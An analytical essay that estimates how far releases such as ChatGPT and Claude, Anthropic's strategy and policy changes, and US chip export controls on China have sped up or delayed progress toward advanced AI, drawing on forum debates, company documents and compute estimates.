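Investment and relevance tie as the largest sources of disagreement, slightly ahead of pass-through. But this ranking depends on the range used for each factor, and the range for pass-through excludes both the view that early gains vanish and the view that they grow. A range from 0.1 to 2 would make pass-through by far the largest source of disagreement, and the combined estimate would then range from less than a day to eight months.

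All three numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval is only four days to seven weeks. But people don't choose the numbers independently, because their general view of what drives technology influences all three.

### Does an early gain grow or fade?

Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) suggested helping a lab that takes safety more seriously than its competitors. He thought such a lab could make large profits without speeding AI up much, as long as it never released anything more advanced than its rivals already had. In the comments, he and a critic argued about pass-through. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later added that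 he hadn't meant to imply that his views were unaffected by this.

The critic argued that releasing a product some number of months early brings advanced AI forward by at least that much. An early product brings forward investment, demand for chips and the arrival of new researchers, and better AI then helps those researchers build the next system. simeon_c, of SaferAI, tentatively made the same argument about Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024. simeon_c guessed that its release would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months and general AI forward by more.

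Karnofsky thought this moved much too quickly from an early product to early advanced AI. He imagined OpenAI releasing ChatGPT a few months later but GPT-4 on the same date. He thought existing labs had enough money to work at close to full speed in the meantime. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable, and image generators such as Midjourney would also have attracted investors. Some event like ChatGPT's release was almost bound to happen before advanced AI arrived, so he saw no reason why having it three months early should bring advanced AI forward by more than three months. Politicians would also have noticed AI later, so any regulation that slowed it down might have been delayed too.

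Compounding progress doesn't settle the argument. Suppose the speed of AI progress depends only on the field's current state, including its money, staff and models. If a release brings all of these forward by three months, the field follows the same path three months early, so pass-through is exactly 1, however strongly progress compounds.

Pass-through is above 1 if the early product brings something else forward by more time than the product itself was brought forward. For example, a chatbot released three months early might lead a company to order chips a year sooner. Pass-through is below 1 if progress has to wait for something else, such as new chip factories.

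The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the next impressive product would have persuaded the same company three months later. Karnofsky described two possibilities. If ChatGPT raised investors' enthusiasm as far as it would go, and money and staff then needed time to arrive, a later launch would have delayed everything that followed. If investment instead depends on the best capabilities people can see, the launch date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4 came out on time. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

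The two views predict different things about later milestones. If the critic is right, the acceleration is larger for more distant milestones, and a series of early releases can bring a milestone forward by more than the sum of their head starts. If Karnofsky is right, the acceleration never exceeds the original head start, and it may shrink when the next big release arrives. Spending records can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what spending would have been without ChatGPT. The critic would expect the long boom in data centres after 2023, and so would Karnofsky, because GPT-4 could have set off the same boom.

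Karnofsky's argument is stronger for ChatGPT, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was going to release it soon. The critic's reasoning fits GPT-3 better, because no other lab announced a comparable model for a year, so a sceptical manager at Google might have waited a long time for another reason to change plans.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that enough time remains for the later event to make up for the missing one. That was reasonable in 2022 if advanced AI was at least several years away. It is less safe for a decision made now, because some forecasters expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in early 2027. An algorithm found two months early would have little time to lose its value or to compound, so its pass-through should be close to 1. Chips ordered today might arrive too late to affect the milestone.

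### Is the limit computing power or ideas?

The chain of factors never gives more than a few months, yet some people think OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by years. In a forum discussion in early 2023, one participant guessed that without OpenAI the world would have waited another three to seven years for something like ChatGPT, but said they had little confidence in this range. The guess also covers a much larger decision than the chatbot's release, because it includes OpenAI's choice to build GPT-3 and to train models with human feedback.

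Extra compute alone could hardly save years. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a release would have to raise it to eleven times what it would otherwise have been, and keep it there, to save two years. Carl Shulman makes a similar calculation about regulation in a note in Karnofsky's essay. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a developer who ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of the resources of those who obey them is only two years behind. Anyone who estimates a shift of years must be assuming a lasting change in the growth rate, or an idea that others would have been slow to find or try.

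The forum participant described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, only the price of compute matters, so OpenAI's early models don't change the final date. They help people by spreading development over a longer period, which gives the public warning and gives safety researchers real systems to study.

In the second world, only ideas and expensive experiments matter, so taking one step early brings forward all the later ones. OpenAI's bet on scaling up language models uses up years there that people could have spent preparing. The participant thought the real world was closer to the second world.

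Another participant objected that the lost years might not have been worth much. Before language models, many safety researchers expected advanced AI to behave like a conventional computer program, and much of their work may have led nowhere. If useful preparation can begin only when language models exist, then their early arrival also starts the preparation early. Suppose they arrived three years early:

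| Pass-through | Advanced AI arrives early by | Preparation time, if useful work could start before language models | Preparation time, if it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (compute is the limit) | 0 | Unchanged | 3 years longer |
| 0.5 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years shorter | 1.5 years longer |
| 1 (ideas are the limit) | 3 years | 3 years shorter | Unchanged |

People can therefore agree completely about the acceleration and still disagree about whether it did harm. The first participant accepted this framing and guessed that language models always arrive a fairly predictable time before general AI, because they are useful enough to drive the rest of its development. The bottom row of the table shows this view.

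The compute-limited picture, like the forecasting models that take compute as given, leaves out investors who see a successful chatbot and pay for more chips. It therefore supports a pass-through of zero only for releases that don't attract much lasting investment.

The limit has also changed. Before GPT-3, Google had the chips to train a giant language model but didn't train one, which fits the second picture. *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, an investor's essay, describes the large labs as increasingly short of compute, partly because memory manufacturers will need at least two years to expand production. If that is right, a persuasive demonstration should save less time now than it did in 2020, because labs can't quickly buy many more chips with the money it attracts.

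### Problems that better arithmetic can't fix

Nobody can check how accurate an estimate of ChatGPT's effect on AI timelines is, so someone can go on repeating a figure for years even if it is wrong by a factor of eighty. A weather forecaster who was regularly that far off would soon lose their audience.

The effects of releases are probably also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few releases account for most of the total. Suppose that 99 of 100 releases each bring a milestone forward by one day and the other by a year. The average is nearly five days, but a researcher who studies ten at random has a 90% chance of missing the large one and concluding that each release saves a day. The critic in the ChatGPT dispute used this to argue for a high estimate, because anyone who judges the biggest success by ordinary products will probably underestimate it.

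But looking at the most famous case can also make its effect seem too large. Suppose ten releases each bring a milestone forward by two weeks, and estimates of their effects are typically off by two weeks in either direction. The highest estimate will be about five weeks on average, even though that release did no more than the others. The overestimate grows if people also credit ChatGPT with investment that GPT-4 or image generators attracted. Whether people overestimate or underestimate the most famous release depends on whether the true effects vary more than the errors do, and nobody has measured either for AI.

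Labs also respond to each other, which makes the effect of any one of them very sensitive to how strongly they respond. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic shortens timelines at least a little, because competition encourages other companies to release products sooner. Suppose that one of two labs moves its next release forward by a month, and that for every month one lab gains, the other moves its own release forward by a fraction r of a month. The first lab's release ends up early by

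1 / (1 − r²) months

If r is 0.5, this comes to 1.3 months, and if r is 0.9, it is more than five months. In practice, the reactions would stop when a lab had nothing ready to release. A historian who saw two labs hurrying each other along would struggle to tell whether r was 0.5 or 0.9, or which lab had started it.

Finally, estimates for single decisions can add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose the AI boom began a year early and needed OpenAI's chatbot, Microsoft's money and Nvidia's chips. If removing any one of them would have delayed the boom by a year, the estimate for each is one year, and the three add up to three years. Each estimate is correct, but adding them is a mistake. When several causes would each have been enough alone, the estimates add up to too little. Rules exist for dividing one total among several contributors, but the resulting shares don't measure how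 much later a milestone would have come without one of them.

The researcher raised a version of this problem in the ChatGPT dispute, in the discussion of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), which defends early work on training models with human feedback. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, then the transformer, GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and the decisions of Google's managers presumably deserve credit for large sums too. The researcher thought such claims would soon add up to far more than the amount by which AI investment could have varied.

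The researcher later conceded that this was too strict. For independent causes, the squares of the typical effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically differs from what people expected by $100 billion, a hundred causes could each move it by $10 billion up or down, since 100 × 10² = 100². Many causes can therefore have large effects at once, provided that some raise investment and others lower it.

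Adding up estimates is still a useful way to check a method. The critic's range for ChatGPT was centred on 12 weeks. If each of the thirty major releases between late 2022 and the end of 2025 had saved that much time, the total would be almost seven years, so those three years of progress would otherwise have taken about ten. Someone who accepts 12 weeks for ChatGPT should either accept that conclusion or explain why most other releases saved much less time.

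### Which errors shrink with more data?

Averaging helps only with errors that the estimates don't share. If each of n estimates has a random error of typical size s, and all of them have the same bias b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + s²/n)

If each estimate has a random error of eight weeks and all of them share a bias of four weeks, a single estimate is typically off by about nine weeks and the average of sixteen by about four and a half. Averaging thousands of estimates would still leave an error of about four weeks. The shared bias might arise because the estimators all assumed that no other company was about to launch a popular chatbot.

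Better data would make some of the numbers in the chain more certain. Company accounts and chip sales show how much investment rose, but not how much of that rise would have happened anyway. If labs disclosed how they divide their chips between research and serving customers, it would be easier to judge how relevant the extra money was to advanced AI. Randomly chosen launch dates would help show how strongly rivals usually respond.

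In the imaginary example, knowing that the extra investment was exactly, say, 4.5% would narrow the range from eightyfold to about eighteenfold (three days to nine weeks). Knowing the relevance of the money as well would narrow it to between one and four weeks. The remaining spread would all come from pass-through, and company accounts can't show when investors would have become excited about AI without ChatGPT.

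## Has Anthropic sped up the AI race?

In spring 2023, a critic guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months in the previous nine months. Anthropic has written at length about how it tries not to speed up its rivals, and journalists have reported why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did. This evidence makes it possible to check the guess step by step.

### The founding and the first Claude

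In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues, and early the next year they founded Anthropic. Several of the founders had led the training of GPT-3. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile. The founders always intended to deploy AI systems as well as do research. The company's May 2021 funding announcement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, gave its goal as research toward "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" that it would then deploy.

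Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. That summer the company, which had about fifty employees, decided not to release it. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei suspected that he had been right to wait, but called the decision "not totally clear-cut". On a podcast in February 2026, he again said that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race, NDTV reported.

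If Claude would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, withholding it delayed the boom by about three months. The delay was probably shorter, because few people had heard of Anthropic and even a good chatbot from it might have attracted little notice.

### Written statements and private assurances

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the month Claude went on sale, that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had begun offering Claude to customers now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also wrote that safety research should not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the leading ones.

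None of this was a promise to stay behind the frontier (the most capable models available), but the reported private assurances went further. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives that wording and adds that Anthropic never made it a hard public commitment.

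Gwern described having a similar conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after somebody else had released something better. An Anthropic employee recalled that, before joining, they had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, with no rule against advancing the state of the art. Both accounts come from the discussion of *Anthropic release Claude 3*, where another participant quoted a prediction from a leaked pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern didn't think this contradicted the assurance, since a company can hold a large lead in models it hasn't released.

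Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 started the argument. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* announced "a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, noted that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores in the year since its release. But Anthropic had mostly compared its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, with the original GPT-4. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which *Anthropic release Claude 3* found scores for both. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3 on a word-puzzle test by one participant in the argument.

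One critic in that discussion argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 was the best model. If it was, the company had done what it had led people to think it wouldn't do, and if it wasn't, the announcement was wrong to say so. A model roughly level with its rival's does little to advance the field by itself, so any acceleration of timelines had to come from OpenAI's response. simeon_c guessed that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next models forward by about three months, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI changed its schedule.

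### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This commitment was public and written, unlike the assurance Moskovitz remembered.

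Anthropic then loosened parts of the policy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It activated the next level of safeguards in May 2025 and later described the cost to the business as reasonable. Up to then, the policy had not visibly forced it to stop training.

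In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with plans it expected to carry out whatever its competitors did, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to ambiguous tests of dangerous capabilities, slow government action, and the possibility that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards at the higher levels alone. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

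*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A critic replied in the discussion that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional, and that the text had read as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its word.

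In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to increase it further.

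METR estimates that Anthropic's research was moving at about twice its historical rate in October, which suggests that the company may be close to this threshold. But OpenAI is so close behind, or ahead, that Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a lead. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The policy in effect accounts for replaceability, because Anthropic promises to wait only when waiting wouldn't let a less careful rival go ahead.

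The rewrite may therefore have removed a future delay. The length of that delay depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, and for how long.

### Did Anthropic make OpenAI launch sooner?

The critic who argued with Karnofsky about pass-through gave the estimate of three to five months. The critic called the figures vague and based them mostly on the belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because Anthropic existed. The critic also credited Anthropic with two significant new features across the industry, and said OpenAI would have to respond with something impressive to Anthropic's offer to let Claude read about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once.

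Taken literally, the estimate means that the field made twelve to fourteen months of progress in nine months. A company that had recently employed about fifty people would have sped up the whole field by a third to a half, unless much of the gain was still to come through compounding.

There is decent evidence for the claim about ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that used it. People with knowledge of the company told reporters that some executives then worried that rivals would release chatbots first. These executives also hoped that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. They changed the plan, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. The Atlantic's 2023 account identified the rival as Anthropic, reporting that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

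Some people had suspected this earlier. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant believed that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The Atlantic's later report should raise that estimate.

But Anthropic wasn't the only possible threat. VentureBeat's *Who will compete with ChatGPT?* reports that in early 2023 DeepMind's chief executive said the lab was considering a private test of its own chatbot, Sparrow, later that year. OpenAI's leaders also seem to have been nearly indifferent about releasing ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that nobody there was "that enamored" of it, and notes that the company nearly didn't release it. A rumour about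 Claude could easily have tipped such a close decision, as could many other things.

The change gave the public a chatbot only a few months sooner, because the original plan was to release one with GPT-4. Its effect on when general AI arrives is less certain. In the dispute over ChatGPT, the researcher estimated the effect at 1 to 4 weeks and the critic at 8 to 16. If there is an even chance that the rumour about Claude caused the change, the expected effect of Anthropic's existence through ChatGPT is half of these estimates, or 0.5 to 8 weeks.

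The claim that Anthropic sped up GPT-4's release is much weaker. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, in line with its plan from before ChatGPT's launch, so the competition that followed ChatGPT doesn't appear to have brought the release forward. Fear of Anthropic might have influenced that plan, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

So the estimate of three to five months looks too high for that period. Several weeks is easier to defend, and nearly all of that estimate depends on the rumour about Claude.

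That would also mean that withholding Claude didn't stop it from affecting the race. One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* ranked the options from least to most accelerating: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, letting competitors hear about it, showing it off in public, and releasing it. Anthropic seems to have aimed for complete secrecy and ended up with competitors hearing about Claude. The same participant insisted that the ChatGPT release was still OpenAI's action.

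### Chips, staff and coding agents

Anthropic's demand for computing power was small in 2022 and is now enormous. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were operating worldwide. If none of Anthropic's chips would have existed without the company, the level-shift rule implies that it sped up AI by about three weeks. The figure is lower if we account for the many chips that other customers would have bought.

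Moving existing chips between labs can also affect timelines. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved chips from a lab with weaker models to one of the leaders, without adding to the world's stock. If the milestone depends on the best lab rather than the average one, the deal could bring it forward.

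Anthropic's founding could have delayed the AI boom at first, even if it made the competition fiercer afterwards. Fourteen early employees came from OpenAI, including people who had built GPT-3, and OpenAI may have moved more slowly in 2021 and 2022 without them. If they had stayed, they might have built something like Claude there by the spring of 2022, and OpenAI might have released it.

Anthropic's largest effect on the race may be recent. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Epoch AI connects the wider surge in demand to coding and to agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That much revenue gives rivals a strong reason to build their own coding agents, and it funds the chips to train better ones. The agents also speed up AI research directly.

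In the March 2026 exchange about safety-minded researchers, one participant argued that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind partly because its staff took the idea of AI improving itself more seriously than people at other labs did. If so, Anthropic may have pursued automated research earlier than a typical replacement would have.

Competition with Anthropic could amount to a rate shift. If it has made the other leading labs 5% faster since the start of 2025, they are about five weeks ahead of where they would otherwise be, and the lead is still growing. The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured the real number. OpenAI's coding models have also sold well, and some of Anthropic's customers would have bought those without Anthropic.

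### Would the race have been as fast without it?

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, answered the critic in 2023 that with so many companies in the race, he expected each to feel plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did. The critic replied that hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI at the time, and that Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months.

The critic had a point about 2023, but Karnofsky's argument has become stronger since. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Anthropic is now clearly at the frontier, but if it disappeared, Google would still be close behind OpenAI. Karnofsky was more worried about acceleration in mid-2022 than in 2023, because by 2023 ChatGPT had already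 started the boom.

Anthropic's main defence is that the benefits justify some acceleration. In *Core views on AI safety*, it argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. It also thought that convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models. Anthropic also points to its influence, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require published safety frameworks.

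Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found the 2023 argument unpersuasive because it left out the financial incentives to accelerate and the effect of the company's actions on other labs. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* accepted, for the sake of argument, that researchers need real models to study, but would have stopped scaling until they had worked out how new abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

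These replies don't show that Anthropic's safety research is worthless. Losing a few weeks of preparation would also be much easier to justify than losing five months.

### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

The 2023 critic also predicted that a successful, careful lab would resist any rule that seriously slowed it down, because it would need investors. Amodei's statements about slowing AI down have been mixed. In a CMSWire interview, he said it made him "really angry" when people described him as someone who wanted to do so. His father had died of an illness a few years before better treatment for it arrived.

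In September 2026, however, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs. The government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

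If such a model appeared once a year and all progress stopped during the wait, each year's progress would take fourteen or fifteen months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that burden smaller competitors. Amodei had rejected the same accusation in 2024, telling Perrigo that much of what Anthropic advocated would not help large companies. The proposal counts only partly against the critic's prediction, because a law that binds every lab disadvantages Anthropic far less than slowing down alone, which it has declined to promise.

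### Documents that would settle it

The likely direction of most of these effects is clearer than their size. Better evidence exists for many of them, mostly in company files.

| Possible effect | Likely direction | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding Claude in 2022 | Delay, three months at most | Anthropic's launch plans and demand forecasts from that summer |
| Rumours about Claude hastening ChatGPT | Acceleration, probably days to weeks | OpenAI executives' messages from October and November 2022 |
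| Fear of Anthropic hastening GPT-4 | Little or none | OpenAI's successive release schedules from August 2022 |
| Claude 3 hastening OpenAI's next models | Acceleration, size unknown | OpenAI's schedules just before and after March 2024 |
| Anthropic's demand for chips | Acceleration, probably under three weeks up to 2025 | Chip suppliers' order books, showing which factories they expanded and for whom |
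| Success of its coding agents | Acceleration, possibly the largest effect | Rivals' budgets for coding agents, with their stated reasons |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Acceleration, if the pledge would have held | Anthropic's unredacted risk reports and any internal plans for a pause |

Some of these documents may become public. A lawsuit has already released Altman's 2015 email to Musk. Messages from the two weeks before ChatGPT's launch would be more useful than any further interviews. Notes of Amodei's conversations with Moskovitz could show whether he made a promise, but not whether breaking it made OpenAI move faster.

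## How much delay have export controls and voluntary restraint bought?

The accusation that Anthropic sped AI up depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it, and claims to have slowed AI down depend on the same kind of counterfactual. A lab that waits six months to release a model delays a later milestone by six months only if nobody else releases an equivalent in the meantime and nobody makes up the lost time before the milestone.

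People rarely check claims of credit as strictly as claims of blame. But a company that answers its critics by saying rivals would have gone ahead anyway can't also claim that its own pause gave the world six extra months.

### Four years of chip rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within them, and DeepSeek used it for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Commerce tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia brought out another compliant chip, the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before Commerce began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

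US policy then loosened. In May 2025 the government withdrew the "diffusion rule", a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The government also let H20 sales resume three months after halting them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but Beijing then restricted the imports. In December 2025 President Trump decided to license some stronger chips. The first of Nvidia's H200s did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August 2026, because China was issuing its own import licences case by case. Each company's American licence probably covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

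Other changes in 2026 tightened the rules. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that in May, Commerce confirmed that it requires licences for sales of the best chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 16 November it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must now identify their end users, and exporters need extra licences to sell advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, but CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over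 chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

As of the start of December 2026, Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips, but they can import limited numbers of H200s and rent some computing capacity abroad under closer supervision.

### From missing chips to months

Most published estimates of the controls' effect count chips or dollars, not months. The rule for a lasting rise in compute can convert one into the other:

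delay to Chinese labs = ln(compute without controls / compute with controls) / ln(yearly growth in compute)

An estimate of how much compute Chinese labs had under export controls has to include every source, such as stockpiled and smuggled chips, rented foreign capacity and chips made in China.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

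The newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000. The similarity offers only limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk started from an older estimate by the think tank CNAS, and Epoch AI's count of dealers follows the same CNAS model.

If Chinese companies had spent what they actually did but bought chips on the same terms as American companies, China would have had roughly 3.6 million H100 equivalents of AI compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, so the American share was about 14.4 million, and a quarter of that is 3.6 million.

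The next table compares 3.6 million with several counts of what they actually had, assuming that compute grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Chinese compute at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and home-made chips | 1.2 million | 11 months |
| With smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.5 million | 9 months |
| With smuggled chips, middle estimate | 1.9 million | 6.5 months |
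| With smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.8 million | 2.5 months |
| Middle estimate plus 670,000 rented abroad | 2.5 million | 3.5 months |

The rented capacity is the least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The top of that range is more than China would have owned without controls, which would mean the controls had caused no delay. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total. Adding up the supply, including rented capacity, gives 2.7 million, and estimating how much compute China's AI companies need gives 2.8 million. Either figure implies a delay of less than three months.

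The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. With the same budgets, these companies could have bought 1.6 times as much compute without the controls, which implies a delay of just under five months.

But Chinese companies' budgets might not have been fixed. If they would have spent half as much as American companies had better chips been available, the middle estimate rises from 6.5 months to more than 13. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. The controls mattered less to the extent that a lack of money was holding the labs back.

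The time needed to close the same gap also depends on the growth rate. It takes 11 months if Chinese compute only doubles each year, but about three months if software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year on top of the growth in chips.

Copying also makes a shortage of chips less damaging. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By the rule above, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of nearly two years, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If the lag caused by the controls shrinks in the same proportion, being 6.5 months behind in compute means being about two months behind in capability. This adjustment is rough because the richest Chinese companies have more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu.

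The seven-month lag alone doesn't show how much delay the controls caused, because without them Chinese labs might still have lagged or might have caught up.

### Is the effect growing?

Stockpiles postpone the effect of a chip ban. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a large purchase of chips just before the rules took effect. But when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a stockpile that would have met all demand in a given year would meet less than a tenth of demand two years later.

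Domestic chips have not filled the gap left by export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei 910Cs, and that the Nvidia cluster would be easier to build and run. If these forecasts are right, the controls are causing a rate shift, and the delay will keep growing.

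The rules could also change again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. One forecaster expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60% of the AI compute China acquired in 2026. That forecast now looks too high, with the first deliveries arriving only in August.

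Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly acknowledged the chip shortage, according to Feith, a former US official. GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which some Chinese developers said the lack of chips was slowing the country's efforts to catch up. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, said the gap with the United States may be widening.

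Executives who want permission to import chips have a reason to complain about shortages, but a company that sells AI models has little to gain from saying its models are falling behind. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic at a meeting with Xi in February 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that he said his worries about chips had eased, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Ren also had a commercial interest in saying so, because Huawei sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's.

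### Could the controls have sped China up?

Some critics think export controls have forced Chinese engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 article which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. DeepSeek's models are the usual example.

Scarcity would cancel the delay only if it made Chinese labs about 1.9 times as efficient with 1.9 million H100 equivalents as they would have been with 3.6 million. Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute innovate any faster, since testing new algorithms takes many chips. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models.

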